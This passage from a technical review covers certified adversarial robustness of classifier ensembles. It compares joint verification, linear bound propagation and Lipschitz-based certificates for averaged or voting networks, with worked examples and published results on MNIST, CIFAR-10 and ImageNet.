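The bound already accounts for the counterexample, whose two members return different labels at x. At least one of them is therefore wrong there without any attack, and that error counts towards e. If such errors are rare, inputs where a cascade switches from one certified label to another are also rare. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, a longer work from 2023, presents the same algorithm and main result.

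The theorem offers little support for the cascades that Wong and colleagues trained. Their CIFAR-10 networks mislabel more than 30% of unaltered images, which makes the first term very large. They also trained and certified these networks at r, not 2r. To protect a radius r, Blum and colleagues recommend training each network for 2r and removing only the training inputs on which it is robust at 2r. They did no experiments and left open whether current training methods would keep making progress on the remaining inputs. They also assume that the correct label never changes within r of an input.

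Blum and colleagues prove that robustness at r alone is not always enough. In their example, each input lies on one side of a midpoint that an attacker can reach from either side. A classifier can label every input correctly and label each midpoint by coin toss, which makes it robust at r on half of the inputs on average. But if there are infinitely many midpoints, no training method can guarantee an error rate under attack below one half. The larger radius is therefore necessary in general when members are robust on at most half of the inputs. Ordinary boosting, which trains members in sequence and combines them by vote, works without the larger radius when members are robust on more than half.

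## What more can be proved by verifying all members against the same perturbation?

The counting rule and the repaired cascade both start from separate proofs for each member. Each proof accounts for the worst perturbation for that member, but an attacker must give every member the same altered input. Joint verification checks whether any single perturbation changes the ensemble's answer. If none does within a given distance, the ensemble is certified at that distance, which may exceed every member's own radius.

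### One perturbation instead of several

Suppose the ensemble adds up its members' scores. Let mᵢ(δ) be member i's score for the ensemble's label A minus its score for a rival label j, after the input moves by δ. It is negative where the member prefers j. If each minimum runs over all δ of size at most r, then

min [m₁(δ) + … + m_N(δ)] ≥ min m₁(δ) + … + min m_N(δ).

At any δ, each mᵢ(δ) is at least its own minimum, so their sum is at least the sum of the minima. The ensemble prefers A to j everywhere within r if the minimum of the sum over that region is positive, and it keeps label A if this holds for every rival j. Dividing by N gives the same result for averages.

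For example, suppose only two perturbations are possible. The first gives two members margins of −1 and 3, and the second gives them 3 and −1. The margins sum to 2 either way, so neither perturbation changes the ensemble's prediction. Verifying the members separately can't prove this, because each has a minimum margin of −1 and these add up to −2.

The two sides are equal when one perturbation is the worst for every member, as it is for identical copies of a network. Joint verification proves more only if the members are most vulnerable in different directions. It requires no assumption that they are, because the left side includes their combined response to each perturbation.

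The same reasoning applies to a hard vote, although it has no margins to add up. Class A can lose only if a single perturbation changes the votes of enough members.

### The three lines, solved

In the three-line example, counting the members' certificates gives a radius of d. Member i has the score sᵢ(x) = d − uᵢ·x, and the normals u₁, u₂ and u₃ point 120 degrees apart, so they add up to zero.

With score averaging, the scores sum to 3d − (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)·x = 3d at every x. Their average is always d, so no perturbation of any size changes the label. Minimizing each score separately would prove robustness only for r below d, because each score can fall to d − r, which makes the average of the minima d − r.

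For a hard vote to return B, two members must return B at the same input. If these are members 1 and 2, then u₁·x and u₂·x must both be at least d, so (u₁ + u₂)·x must be at least 2d. Since u₁ + u₂ = −u₃, which has length 1, x must have length at least 2d. The corner of the triangle where the two boundaries meet is exactly that far from the input, so the robust radius is 2d.

Under the max-margin rule, the radius is 4d. If the input moves a distance t straight towards the first boundary, the scores become d − t, d + t/2 and d + t/2. Member 1 returns B as soon as t exceeds d, but its margin of t − d overtakes the others' only when t exceeds 4d. By symmetry, the label also changes at 4d when the input moves straight towards either of the other boundaries. In every other direction, the label changes at a greater distance or not at all.

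| Combination rule | Radius provable from the members' certificates | Exact robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| Hard vote | d | 2d |
| Max-margin | d | 4d |
| Score averaging | d | unlimited |

These gains depend on the angle between the boundaries. Two boundaries at distance d whose normals form an angle φ meet at a distance of d/cos(φ/2), which is 2d at 120 degrees but only 1.15d at 60 degrees. The unlimited radius also requires scores without a cap, because far beyond a corner two members return B and only the third member's growing score for A balances them. If every score had the same upper and lower limits, the two would eventually outweigh the third.

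### Exact verification of a merged ensemble

For real networks, a program called a verifier has to search for the perturbation. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022) describes how to give the verifier a whole ensemble by merging its members into one large network. All members receive the same input and run side by side, and a final layer averages their scores. Because averaging is linear, a verifier built for single networks can handle the merged network.

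The difficulty comes from the ReLU neurons that many networks use, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If a neuron's input z stays positive, or stays negative, throughout the region that the verifier checks, the neuron is *stable* and behaves linearly there. Otherwise it is *unstable*, and the verifier has to consider both cases.

Mixed-integer programming, an optimization method in which some variables must be whole numbers, handles the two cases with a variable a that is either 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the neuron's output y must satisfy

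y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver then minimizes the ensemble's margin under these constraints, which gives the left side of the inequality exactly. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can be used instead. It decides whether any input meets a list of logical and arithmetic conditions, including that the ensemble returns a wrong label. If no input does, the ensemble is certified.

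The running time of a well-known mixed-integer verifier grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Merging networks adds up their unstable neurons. For three members with 10 unstable neurons each, checking them separately involves 3 × 2¹⁰ (about 3,000) combinations of cases, while checking them jointly involves 2³⁰ (about a billion). Solvers can rule out most combinations without examining them, but the increase is still severe in practice. Amir's group built MNIST ensembles of five networks, where each network had a single hidden layer of 30 neurons. Their verifier returned no answer within 24 hours for 35% of the queries about a whole ensemble.

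### Checking members in pairs

Amir and colleagues avoided most of this computation by checking only whether one perturbation can make two given members wrong at the same time. These queries typically took a few seconds, and only about 1% exceeded the two-hour limit. Attacks missed many of the shared errors that verification found. In 108,000 pair queries on images of digits and clothing, the verifier found 49,978 shared errors, while the strongest of three attacks found 27,703.

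The group used the answers to choose members. When they replaced a member that often erred together with the others with one that rarely did, the ensemble's accuracy under perturbation rose, and the reverse swap lowered it.

Pair queries could also certify a hard vote. Suppose three or more equally weighted members all return A, and the verifier proves for every pair that no perturbation within r flips both. Then any such perturbation flips at most one member, so A keeps its majority. For three members and two labels this test is exact, and in the three-line example it certifies the full 2d. With five members it is stricter than necessary, because A can lose only if at least three members flip.

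The published pair results are not such certificates. To save time, the verifier checked only the runner-up label for each member, so another wrong label might still win. The ensembles in the study also average scores, so one member that is wrong by a large margin can outweigh several that are right.

### Adding linear bounds before minimizing

*Linear bound propagation* gives up exactness for speed. It encloses the bent response of each unstable neuron between two straight lines and carries these lines through the layers. For member t this produces a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the perturbation:

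m_t(δ) ≥ L_t·δ + c_t for every δ in the region,

where L_t is a list with one slope per input coordinate and c_t is a number. If no coordinate may change by more than r, the bound can fall to c_t − r·‖L_t‖₁, where ‖L_t‖₁ is the sum of the slopes' absolute values.

For an ensemble with weights α_t, the order of the next two steps matters. Minimizing each member's bound first and then averaging gives

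Σ α_t·c_t − r·Σ α_t·‖L_t‖₁.

Averaging the linear bounds first and then minimizing gives

Σ α_t·c_t − r·‖Σ α_t·L_t‖₁.

The second value is never smaller, because slopes with opposite signs cancel before the absolute values are taken. Suppose an input has two pixels, r = 0.5, and two members have c = 1.2 and slopes (1, 2) and (1, −2). Each member's own bound is 1.2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.3, so neither is certified. The averaged slopes are (1, 0), so the ensemble's bound is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and the ensemble is certified. Counting certified members can never certify an input where no member is certified.

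The bound has slack because the gap between the bounding lines and the true response accumulates from layer to layer. A larger radius makes more neurons unstable and widens the gaps. Merging members side by side adds no layers, so the slack in the averaged bound is the weighted average of the members' slacks. However, only the linear part of the members' responses can cancel. A method that returns only each member's lowest possible margin loses the cancellation altogether.

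Verifiers can tighten the bounds with *branch and bound*, which splits an unstable neuron into its two cases, bounds each case separately and repeats the process where necessary. Each additional member adds neurons that may need splitting.

### RobBoost: choosing the weights

*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh, 2019) averages the linear bounds before minimizing. Its method, RobBoost, also chooses the members' weights to make the resulting bound large. It rescales the members' scores to a similar range, then adjusts one weight at a time to reduce a penalty on each pair of training image and rival label whose bound is below 1. The weights are the same for every input, so the ensemble is an ordinary weighted average.

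The team trained 12 small networks for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, with different architectures, using the certified training method of Wong and colleagues. The table gives the *verified error*, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy. The last column shows results for the best single networks of Wong and colleagues.

| Test set and L-infinity radius | Equal weights | RobBoost | Best single network |
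|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.56% | 4.47% | – |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 13.66% | 12.58% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 38.60% | 36.61% | 43.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.68% | 49.51% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74.50% | 74.27% | 78.22% |

Choosing the weights lowered the verified error in all five settings, by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues compare their ensembles with a single network only at 0.3 and 8/255, where the ensembles are better. The single network is better at 2/255, where Wong and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 53.9% for one network, equivalent to a verified error of 46.1%.

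The paper also reports lower error on unaltered images, for instance 9.77% instead of 11.33% on MNIST at 0.3. But all the error rates on unaltered images in the main comparison are multiples of 1/256, which suggests they were measured on 256 images. The MNIST difference would then be four images.

A smaller experiment compared ensembles with their individual members, five networks that shared one architecture and were each trained on a random 80% of the pixels. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the equal average had a higher verified error than the best member (43.94% against 42.98%), while RobBoost's was slightly lower, at 42.84%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, both ensembles reached 53.61%, against 54.73% for the best member. Averaging already trained members therefore reduced verified error by about one percentage point at most.

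Training the members for the joint bound helped more. In a third experiment, each new network was trained to raise the bound of the whole ensemble while the earlier networks stayed fixed. With up to five networks, verified error fell from 39.8% to 34.6% on MNIST and from 51.18% to 49.55% on CIFAR-10. Most of the improvement came from the first two or three networks.

None of these experiments compares the two orders of averaging and minimizing, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from cancellation. Before choosing the weights, the team removed the training images that all members certify and those that no member certifies, which may have reduced that gain. Removing the first group is safe by the inequality above. The paper justifies removing the second by claiming that no ensemble can help on such images, but the two-pixel example contradicts this. The second group made up 2.84%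 of the images on MNIST at 0.3 and 14.11% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### Can one perturbation fool every member?

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) studies ensembles that can reject an input instead of labeling it. Under the *unanimity* rule, the ensemble returns a label only if all members agree, and otherwise rejects the input. The certificate guarantees that no perturbation within the radius makes all members return the same wrong label. This is weaker than the certificates discussed so far, because a perturbation may still turn a correct answer into a rejection. Under the *majority* rule, the ensemble rejects the input unless more than half of the members agree, and the guarantee again excludes only wrong answers.

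One robust member is enough to certify unanimity, because the members then can't all agree on a wrong label. A certificate for the averaged scores is also enough, because if a perturbation made every member score the same wrong label above the correct one, the average would too. Each test can succeed where the other fails, although Jonas and Evans call the second less strict. If one member's margin never falls below 1 and another's can fall to −5, the first test certifies unanimity, but the average may fail. In the two-pixel example, neither member has a certificate, but the average is robust.

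They trained specialists on MNIST and certified them at an L-infinity radius of 0.1 with the bounds that Wong and colleagues use. Each specialist was trained to be robust only for images of certain digits. The unanimity column apparently counts images on which at least one member has its own certificate.

| Ensemble | Unanimity | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| One network for all digits | 72.7% | 72.7% |
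| Two members, even and odd digits | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| Two members, digits grouped by similarity | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Five members, two digits each | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| Ten members, one digit each | 85.4% | 85.6% |

Most of the improvement appears in the unanimity column, so it comes from specialization. Checking the averaged network adds 0.2 to 1.2 points. With five members and the majority rule, counting individual certificates certified almost no images, as expected when each digit has only one specialist. The baseline is also weak. Small networks trained by Wong and colleagues certify more than 95% of MNIST images at the same radius, far more than the ten-member ensemble does.

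Jonas and Evans also tried exact verification, with two small networks and 100 images of digits. When distance was measured as the total change over all pixels, the averaged network had more certified images than either member at every distance. The method was too slow for the larger networks.

### Attackers who mix their attacks

An attacker can also choose between several perturbations at random. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who fixes the probability of each perturbation and a defender who then answers with the single member that has the lowest expected error rate over a small set of images. The ensemble is robust at level α if no mixture of perturbations within the size limit raises that error rate to α or higher.

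Suppose one member fails when the input moves left and another fails when it moves right. No single perturbation fools both, but an attacker who chooses left or right with equal probability fools each member half the time, which gives a value of 0.5. Having members with different weaknesses protects this defender less than it protects an ensemble that combines its members' predictions on each input.

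Gross and colleagues prove that finding such an attack is NP-hard, even for a single image. Their proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, deciding whether some input in a given range produces outputs in another given range. For each limit on these ranges, they build a classifier that errs exactly when the limit is respected. A perturbation that fools all the classifiers then exists only if the original problem has a solution.

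The experiments used ensembles of two or three members with two labels each, on sets of two to four images of at most 10 by 10 pixels. Mixed-integer programming proved several ensembles robust in 4 to 120 seconds. The SMT solver never finished on a robust ensemble within its two-hour limit.

These verdicts guarantee little. All but one of the verdicts in the main results are for α = 1, which an attack reaches only by fooling every member on every image, so they can still hold when an attacker fools every member on three images out of four. The exception, at α = 0.9 with three members and four images, covers only mixtures of two attacks. Suppose an attacker can fool all three members on three of the images and any two members on the fourth. The best mixture of two attacks then has a value of 0.875, which is below 0.9, but a mixture of three reaches 0.917.

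### What current verifiers attempt

Verifiers have improved considerably since these studies. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN also adjusts the enclosing lines to make the final bound as tight as possible. On a merged ensemble, it could therefore adjust them to tighten the bound on the members' average instead of a separate bound for each member.

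The competition includes image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. Two vision transformers, a more complicated type of network, have only about 70,000 parameters each. The largest image classifier has 138 million, but in some of its tasks only a single pixel can change. Verifiers do not solve every task in the competition.

Five averaged members with 700,000 parameters each would make a merged network of 3.5 million parameters, which is within the size range of the image classifiers. But whether a proof succeeds depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on parameters. The CIFAR-100 classifiers were trained with the same kind of bounds that verifiers use, and members without such training would probably be much harder to verify.

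These tools are less suited to ensembles that select a member for each input. One team in the competition wanted to verify a tree of networks in which the first network's output determines which one runs next. Verifiers handle such a switch poorly or not at all, so the team trained a single larger network instead. Neither averaging nor the pair queries for a hard vote needs such a switch.

Ladner and colleagues also report a new standard format for verification tasks, VNN-LIB 2.0, which allows several networks in one query. A user can now ask whether one perturbation fools two members without merging their networks by hand, although the verifier still has to handle the unstable neurons of both.

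## When does averaging the members' scores enlarge the radius?

Petrov and colleagues look for general conditions under which averaging helps. A verifier's results don't provide these, because each result covers only one ensemble at one input. They work out what a certifier can prove about the average, given each member's scores at the input and a bound on how fast those scores can change.

### Keeping the direction of the slopes

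A Lipschitz constant bounds how steep a score can be but ignores the direction of the slope. Petrov and colleagues replace this single number with a set. The *gradient* of a score is the list of its slopes, one per input coordinate. If a score had the same gradient c everywhere, moving the input by δ would change it by c·δ. For a set S of gradients, let ρ_S(δ) be the largest value of c·δ over all c in S. A function f is *S-Lipschitz* if, for all inputs x and y,

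−ρ_S(x − y) ≤ f(y) − f(x) ≤ ρ_S(y − x).

The right side limits how far f can rise between x and y, and the left side limits how far it can fall. For the L2 norm, if S contains every gradient of length up to L, then ρ_S(δ) is L times the length of δ, and the definition reduces to the ordinary Lipschitz constant.

To certify label A, take each rival label j in turn. Let D_j be the set of gradients of j's score minus A's score, and let m_j be A's lead over j at the input. The label stays A for every perturbation δ that satisfies

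ρ_{D_j}(δ) < m_j for every rival j.

In an example from the paper, the input has one coordinate x, class A scores 1 − x and class B scores x − 1. At x = −1, A leads by 4. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the ordinary certificate covers moves of up to 2 in either direction. B's score minus A's has gradient 2 everywhere, so the new condition for a move δ is 2δ < 4. This covers moves of up to 2 to the right and of any size to the left, which are exactly the moves that leave the classifier's answer as A. The certified region can therefore extend further in some directions than in others, and the certified radius is the radius of the largest ball around the input that fits inside it.

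### The certificate for an average

Suppose the ensemble averages its members' scores with fixed weights α_t that add up to one. Let D_j^t be the gradient set of member t, and let M_j be the ensemble's lead over j. The ensemble keeps its label for every δ that satisfies

Σ α_t · ρ_{D_j^t}(δ) < M_j for every rival j.

Every term uses the same δ, as in joint verification. The condition is still conservative because it can combine one member's steepest gradient at one input with another member's steepest gradient at a different input.

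The weights must not depend on the input. In a mixture of experts, a small network called a router sets the weights separately for each input. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) shows that the router adds a term to the Lipschitz bound. With two experts, this term is the difference between their scores multiplied by the slope of the router's weight. If the experts give a label scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and the weight has a slope of 5, the term is 4, however smooth the experts are.

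Petrov and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- Better than every member: the ensemble's certified region contains all the members' regions and more.
- In between: the region contains every perturbation that all members certify, and none that no member certifies.
- Worse than every member: the region is smaller than the part that all the members' regions have in common.

If all the regions are balls, the ensemble's radius is above the largest member radius, between the smallest and the largest, or below the smallest.

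### Members with the same Lipschitz constant

The outcomes are easiest to compare when all members have the same Lipschitz constant L. The average then also has a constant of at most L, and every certified radius is the score margin divided by 2L, so the radii differ only when the margins do. The table shows pairs of equally weighted members and their confidences for three labels.

| How the members' rankings compare | Members' confidences | Members' margins | Average | Ensemble's margin |
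|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top two labels | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.3 and 0.6 | (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.45 |
| Same top label, different runners-up | (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 0 and 0 | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.25 |
| Same top label, different runners-up | (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) | 0.8 and 0.2 | (0.75, 0.05, 0.2) | 0.55 |
| Different top labels | (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 0.8 and 0.8 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 |
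| Different top labels, same runner-up | (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.48, 0.50) | 0.02 and 0.02 | (0.26, 0.48, 0.26) | 0.22 |

If the members agree on the top two labels, the ensemble's margin is the weighted average of theirs, so it can't exceed the largest or fall below the smallest. Petrov and colleagues consider such agreement common, since networks with similar training often rank the leading labels alike. *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) argues that diverse ensembles are more robust, but it covers only this case because it assumes that every member has the same runner-up label. It concludes only that the ensemble is more robust than its weaker member.

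When the members agree on the top label, even if they disagree on the runner-up, each member's lead over any rival is at least its own margin. The ensemble's margin is therefore at least the weighted average of the members' margins. If no runner-up is common to all members, the ensemble's margin exceeds that average, because every rival trails some member's top label by more than that member's margin; otherwise the two are equal. A margin larger than the best member's is harder to achieve, as the pair with margins of 0.8 and 0.2 shows.

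If the members agree on the top label, the ensemble certifies every perturbation δ that all of them certify, even when their gradient sets differ. For such a δ, ρ_{D_j^t}(δ) is below member t's lead over j for every member t, and averaging these inequalities gives the ensemble's condition.

When members disagree on the top label, the radius can fall to zero. If all the weight starts on a member that returns A and gradually shifts to one that returns B, the average must change its label at some point, where its two highest scores are equal. The input then lies on the ensemble's decision boundary, so the robust radius itself is zero, however robust the members are. Exact ties should be rare because the same weights apply to every input, but near-ties have almost the same effect.

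Averaging can correct a mistake only where the members disagree. Where they all return the same label, the ensemble returns it too, so the agreement that protects the radius also prevents a gain in standard accuracy there.

### How large can the gain be?

Petrov and colleagues prove a limit on the margin for members whose scores are confidences. Let r be the largest margin of any member at the input, and let K be the number of labels.

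A member's two highest confidences add up to at most 1 and differ by at most r, so the higher one is at most (1 + r)/2. No label can have a higher average than that. At least (1 − r)/2 of each member's confidence therefore lies outside its top label. The ensemble's runner-up is weakest if all members share the top label and their remaining confidence is spread evenly over the K − 1 rivals. Even then, each rival has an average of (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)). The ensemble's margin is at most the difference between these two averages, and subtracting r gives

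largest possible gain = (1 − r)(K − 2) / (2(K − 1)).

With two labels the gain is zero, because there is only one possible runner-up. With three labels and r = 0 it is 0.25, the gain in the table. Averaging can add less when the best member is already more robust. With ten labels, the gain is 0.18 at r = 0.6 and 0.04 at r = 0.9. If the members share a Lipschitz constant, these two gains enlarge the best member's radius by up to 30% and 5%, respectively.

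An ensemble needs K − 1 members, each with a different runner-up, to reach the limit. By the same reasoning, the gain from N members that agree on the top label is at most (1 − r)(N − 1)/(2N). At r = 0.6, two members can gain at most 0.10, however many labels there are.

Petrov and colleagues also drew 1,000 ensembles of two to four members with random confidences. With equal weights, only a few had a larger margin than their best member, and 43.2% had a smaller margin than their worst. Random members disagree on the top label far more often than trained ones, so this rate is a poor guide to real ensembles.

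### Members with different Lipschitz constants

If two members agree on the top two labels but have different constants L₁ and L₂, the ensemble's certified radius is

(α₁m₁ + α₂m₂) / (2(α₁L₁ + α₂L₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are their margins. In one of the paper's examples, the margins are 1 and 0.75 and the constants are 0.5 and 0.2, so the members' radii are 1 and 1.875. With equal weights, the ensemble's radius is 1.25, which is below the midpoint of 1.44. The formula is a weighted average of the two radii in which each weight is α_t·L_t, so the steeper member counts for more. Using the better member alone gives a larger radius than any mixture.

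The average of two members can have a larger radius than either only if each member is more robust where the other is weaker. Suppose both return class A, but the runner-up is B for member 1 and C for member 2. Then member 2 must have a larger radius against B than member 1, and member 1 must have a larger radius against C than member 2. These conditions mainly exclude pairs in which one member is much more robust than the other, though Petrov and colleagues call such conditions very restrictive. Two members with equal radii and different runners-up always meet them if each member has a single constant for all its scores.

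The paper also gives an upper bound on the gain in radius when the constants differ between members and between pairs of labels, but this bound is loose. If all score differences have a constant of 1 and both members have margins of 0.9, the bound is 0.1, while the argument from confidences above gives a bound of 0.025.

The certificate based on gradient sets can greatly understate the radius when one member is very steep. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) gives a different certificate for a weighted average of a robust member h and an accurate member g. It requires h to have weight α of at least one half and assumes nothing about g. If h's confidence in its label exceeds its confidence in every other class by more than (1 − α)/α throughout the radius, the mixture returns h's label there. This holds because confidences lie between 0 and 1, so g can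 reduce the mixture's lead by at most 1 − α, while h contributes more than 1 − α.

Suppose h has a weight of 0.8, a margin of 0.9 and a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. Its lead may fall from 0.9 to 0.25, so the mixture's certified radius is 0.65, compared with 0.9 for h alone. If g has a margin of 1 and a constant of 500, the formula with α₁ and α₂ gives a radius of only about 0.005.

*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) uses such a mixture with a smoothed network as h. The certificate doesn't depend on g, so g can be the most accurate network available. By adjusting α and the noise level, the method certifies larger radii than a single smoothed network with the same standard accuracy. The mixture's certified radius at an input is never larger than h's, so the improvement comes from combining g's accuracy with an h that has larger radii.

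### What happened with trained networks

Petrov and colleagues tested their theory on networks that Horváth and colleagues had trained. They smoothed each member separately with Gaussian noise, then averaged the results with equal weights. Members smoothed with the same noise level have the same Lipschitz bound, so their margins can be compared directly. Ensembles had six members for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The tests used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 ImageNet images.

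| Test set and noise level | Average margin of the ensemble | Average margin of one member | Average of the best margin at each image | Images where the ensemble beats every member | Images where it is worse than every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0% | 3.3% |
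| ImageNet, 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.4% | 10.2% |

Most images fall in between, as the theory suggests. The ensemble had a larger margin than the single member on 35.5% to 47.6% of the images, depending on the ensemble. On one CIFAR-10 image, the members were divided between "horse" and "deer". Their margins averaged 0.19 and the smallest was 0.09, but the ensemble's was 0.0069. Petrov and colleagues remark that people might hesitate over this image too, so the tiny radius may mean that the ensemble's confidence is more realistic.

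They conclude that anyone who cares about robustness would do better with a single member than with the ensemble. The evidence for this is weak. The average margins differ by at most 0.03 and include images that a classifier mislabels. On one ImageNet image, each of the three members returned a different wrong label with a margin of at least 0.21, while the ensemble's margin was 0.0076. The comparison counts this as a loss of robustness, but certified accuracy and ACR give no credit for a wrong label. The experiments report neither measure, so they don't show that the ensembles would score lower on either.

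The conversion from margin to radius also matters. The Lipschitz bound makes the radius about 0.63 times the noise level times the margin, so at a noise level of 1 no radius can exceed 0.63. The formula of Cohen and colleagues has no such cap, and under it the radius increases much more when a probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, which barely changes the margin. The results also apply only to members that are smoothed before averaging, whereas Horváth and colleagues averaged the members first and then smoothed the ensemble.

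Petrov and colleagues warn that margins and smoothness are not independent. More noise makes the smoothed members less steep, but on CIFAR-10 it also reduced the average margin from 0.76 to 0.46. The radius still grew, from about 0.12 to 0.29, because the Lipschitz bound fell faster than the margin. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a related limit for networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, whose restricted capacity prevents them from learning large margins.

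The other main caveat is that an ensemble can be less robust than the best member at every input and still be the most robust on average over a dataset. Suppose a dataset has two inputs. At the first, member 1 has the confidences (0.9, 0.1, 0) and member 2 has (0.5, 0, 0.5). Their margins are 0.8 and 0, and the ensemble's is 0.45. At the second, the members swap roles. Each member's margin then averages 0.4 over the two inputs, and the ensemble's averages 0.45. The best member is a demanding comparison because it may be a different network at each input. A rule that switched to that member would also need its own certificate, for the same reason that a cascade does.

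### Why the three lines escape the limits

In the three-line example, every member has a radius of d, yet no perturbation changes the label of the averaged scores. The margin stays at d, because averaging can't raise it when there are only two labels and all members agree. The improvement therefore comes entirely from the slopes. In each member, B's score minus A's has the gradient u_t everywhere, where u_t is that member's normal. How much of the improvement a certificate can prove depends on what information about these gradients it uses.

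| What the certificate keeps | Radius of each member | Radius of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the length of each gradient | d | d |
| The direction, but not which way is uphill | d | 1.5d |
| The exact gradient | d | unlimited |

If we consider only the lengths, the average gets the same constant and margin as each member, so its certified radius is also d.

The middle row corresponds to what Petrov and colleagues call the uniform setting, which puts the gradients of all labels into one set per member. The differences within that set always come in opposite pairs, so the certificate must allow for both u_t and −u_t. The ensemble's condition becomes

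(|u₁·δ| + |u₂·δ| + |u₃·δ|)/3 < d.

A perturbation of length t makes the left side largest when it points straight towards or away from a boundary. The left side then equals (t + t/2 + t/2)/3 = 2t/3, so the condition holds for every t below 1.5d. With the exact gradients, the left side is (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)·δ/3, which is always zero because the normals sum to zero.

This is consistent with the theorem that agreement on the top two labels leads to the in-between outcome, because that theorem compares regions. With exact gradients, each member certifies the half-plane on its own side of its boundary. The three half-planes together cover the whole plane, and so does the ensemble's region. The outcome is therefore still in between, even though the radius has gone from d to unlimited. Petrov and colleagues show a milder case, in which two members with narrow regions pointing in different directions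 form an ensemble with a rounder region.

The limits on the *radius* therefore require the stronger assumption that all the gradient sets are symmetric and have the same shape. An ordinary Lipschitz constant always imposes this assumption and discards any cancellation between members. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers that don't rely on Lipschitz bounds may certify more than the theory predicts. The exact set of gradients is hard to compute for a deep network, but a bound that holds only near the input, such as one from linear bound propagation, can preserve some of the gradient directions.

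### Averaging networks that are 1-Lipschitz by design

Some networks are built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 under the L-infinity norm, so their certified radius is half the score margin. Li, Xin and Zhang (2021) averaged such networks in *Boosting Certified ℓ∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model*. Each neuron outputs the largest absolute difference between an input coordinate and its corresponding stored value, plus a constant. If no input coordinate changes by more than t, the neuron's output changes by at most t, and so does each output of the whole network. A weighted average of these networks also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

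For two labels, Li and colleagues prove that the ensemble's radius at a training example is at least the mean of the members' margins if every member labels the example correctly. As the ensemble grows, this mean approaches the expected margin of a randomly trained member. Averaging thus protects against an unlucky training run, but this argument doesn't show that the ensemble has a larger radius than a typical member.

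The guarantee is also weak for small ensembles. For m members with margins between 0 and 1, the mean margin falls short of the expected margin by at most √(log(n/t)/(2m)) on all n training examples, with probability 1 − t. With ten members, 60,000 examples and t = 0.05, this bound is 0.84, so even an expected margin of 1 would guarantee a radius of only 0.16.

The experiments compared an ensemble of ten small networks (about 0.7 million parameters each) and an ensemble of five large ones (about 84 million each) with single networks of the same design. The table gives certified accuracy.

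| Test set and L-infinity radius | One small network | Ten small networks | One large network | Five large networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 75.82% | 78.75% | 93.14% | 92.77% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.1 | 67.39% | 73.43% | 79.01% | 78.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.54% | 33.42% | 35.42% | – |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 7.85% | 10.77% | – | – |

The small networks gained 3 to 6 percentage points, while the large ones lost about half a point. This pattern would fit the capacity limit on margins, since an average of several small networks can represent more functions than a single one can. But some of the figures can't be right. For the ten small networks on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy (33.42%) is higher than the accuracy under attack (31.38%), which is impossible for a sound certificate measured on the same images and at the same radius. The single small network on MNIST has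 a similar discrepancy of half a point. If the attack result is correct, the gain on CIFAR-10 is less than 2 points.

Averaging raised the large MNIST networks' accuracy under attack from 93.88% to 94.99%, although certified accuracy fell. The members' slopes may partly cancel, making the average less steep than the L = 1 bound used in the certificate, in which case the certificate understates the ensemble's robustness. Alternatively, the attack may be worse at finding adversarial examples for an ensemble.

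More recent work has focused on enlarging single networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled a 1-Lipschitz design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy by up to 8% at a radius of 1. The average of several such networks would still be 1-Lipschitz, so any certified gain would have to come from larger margins.

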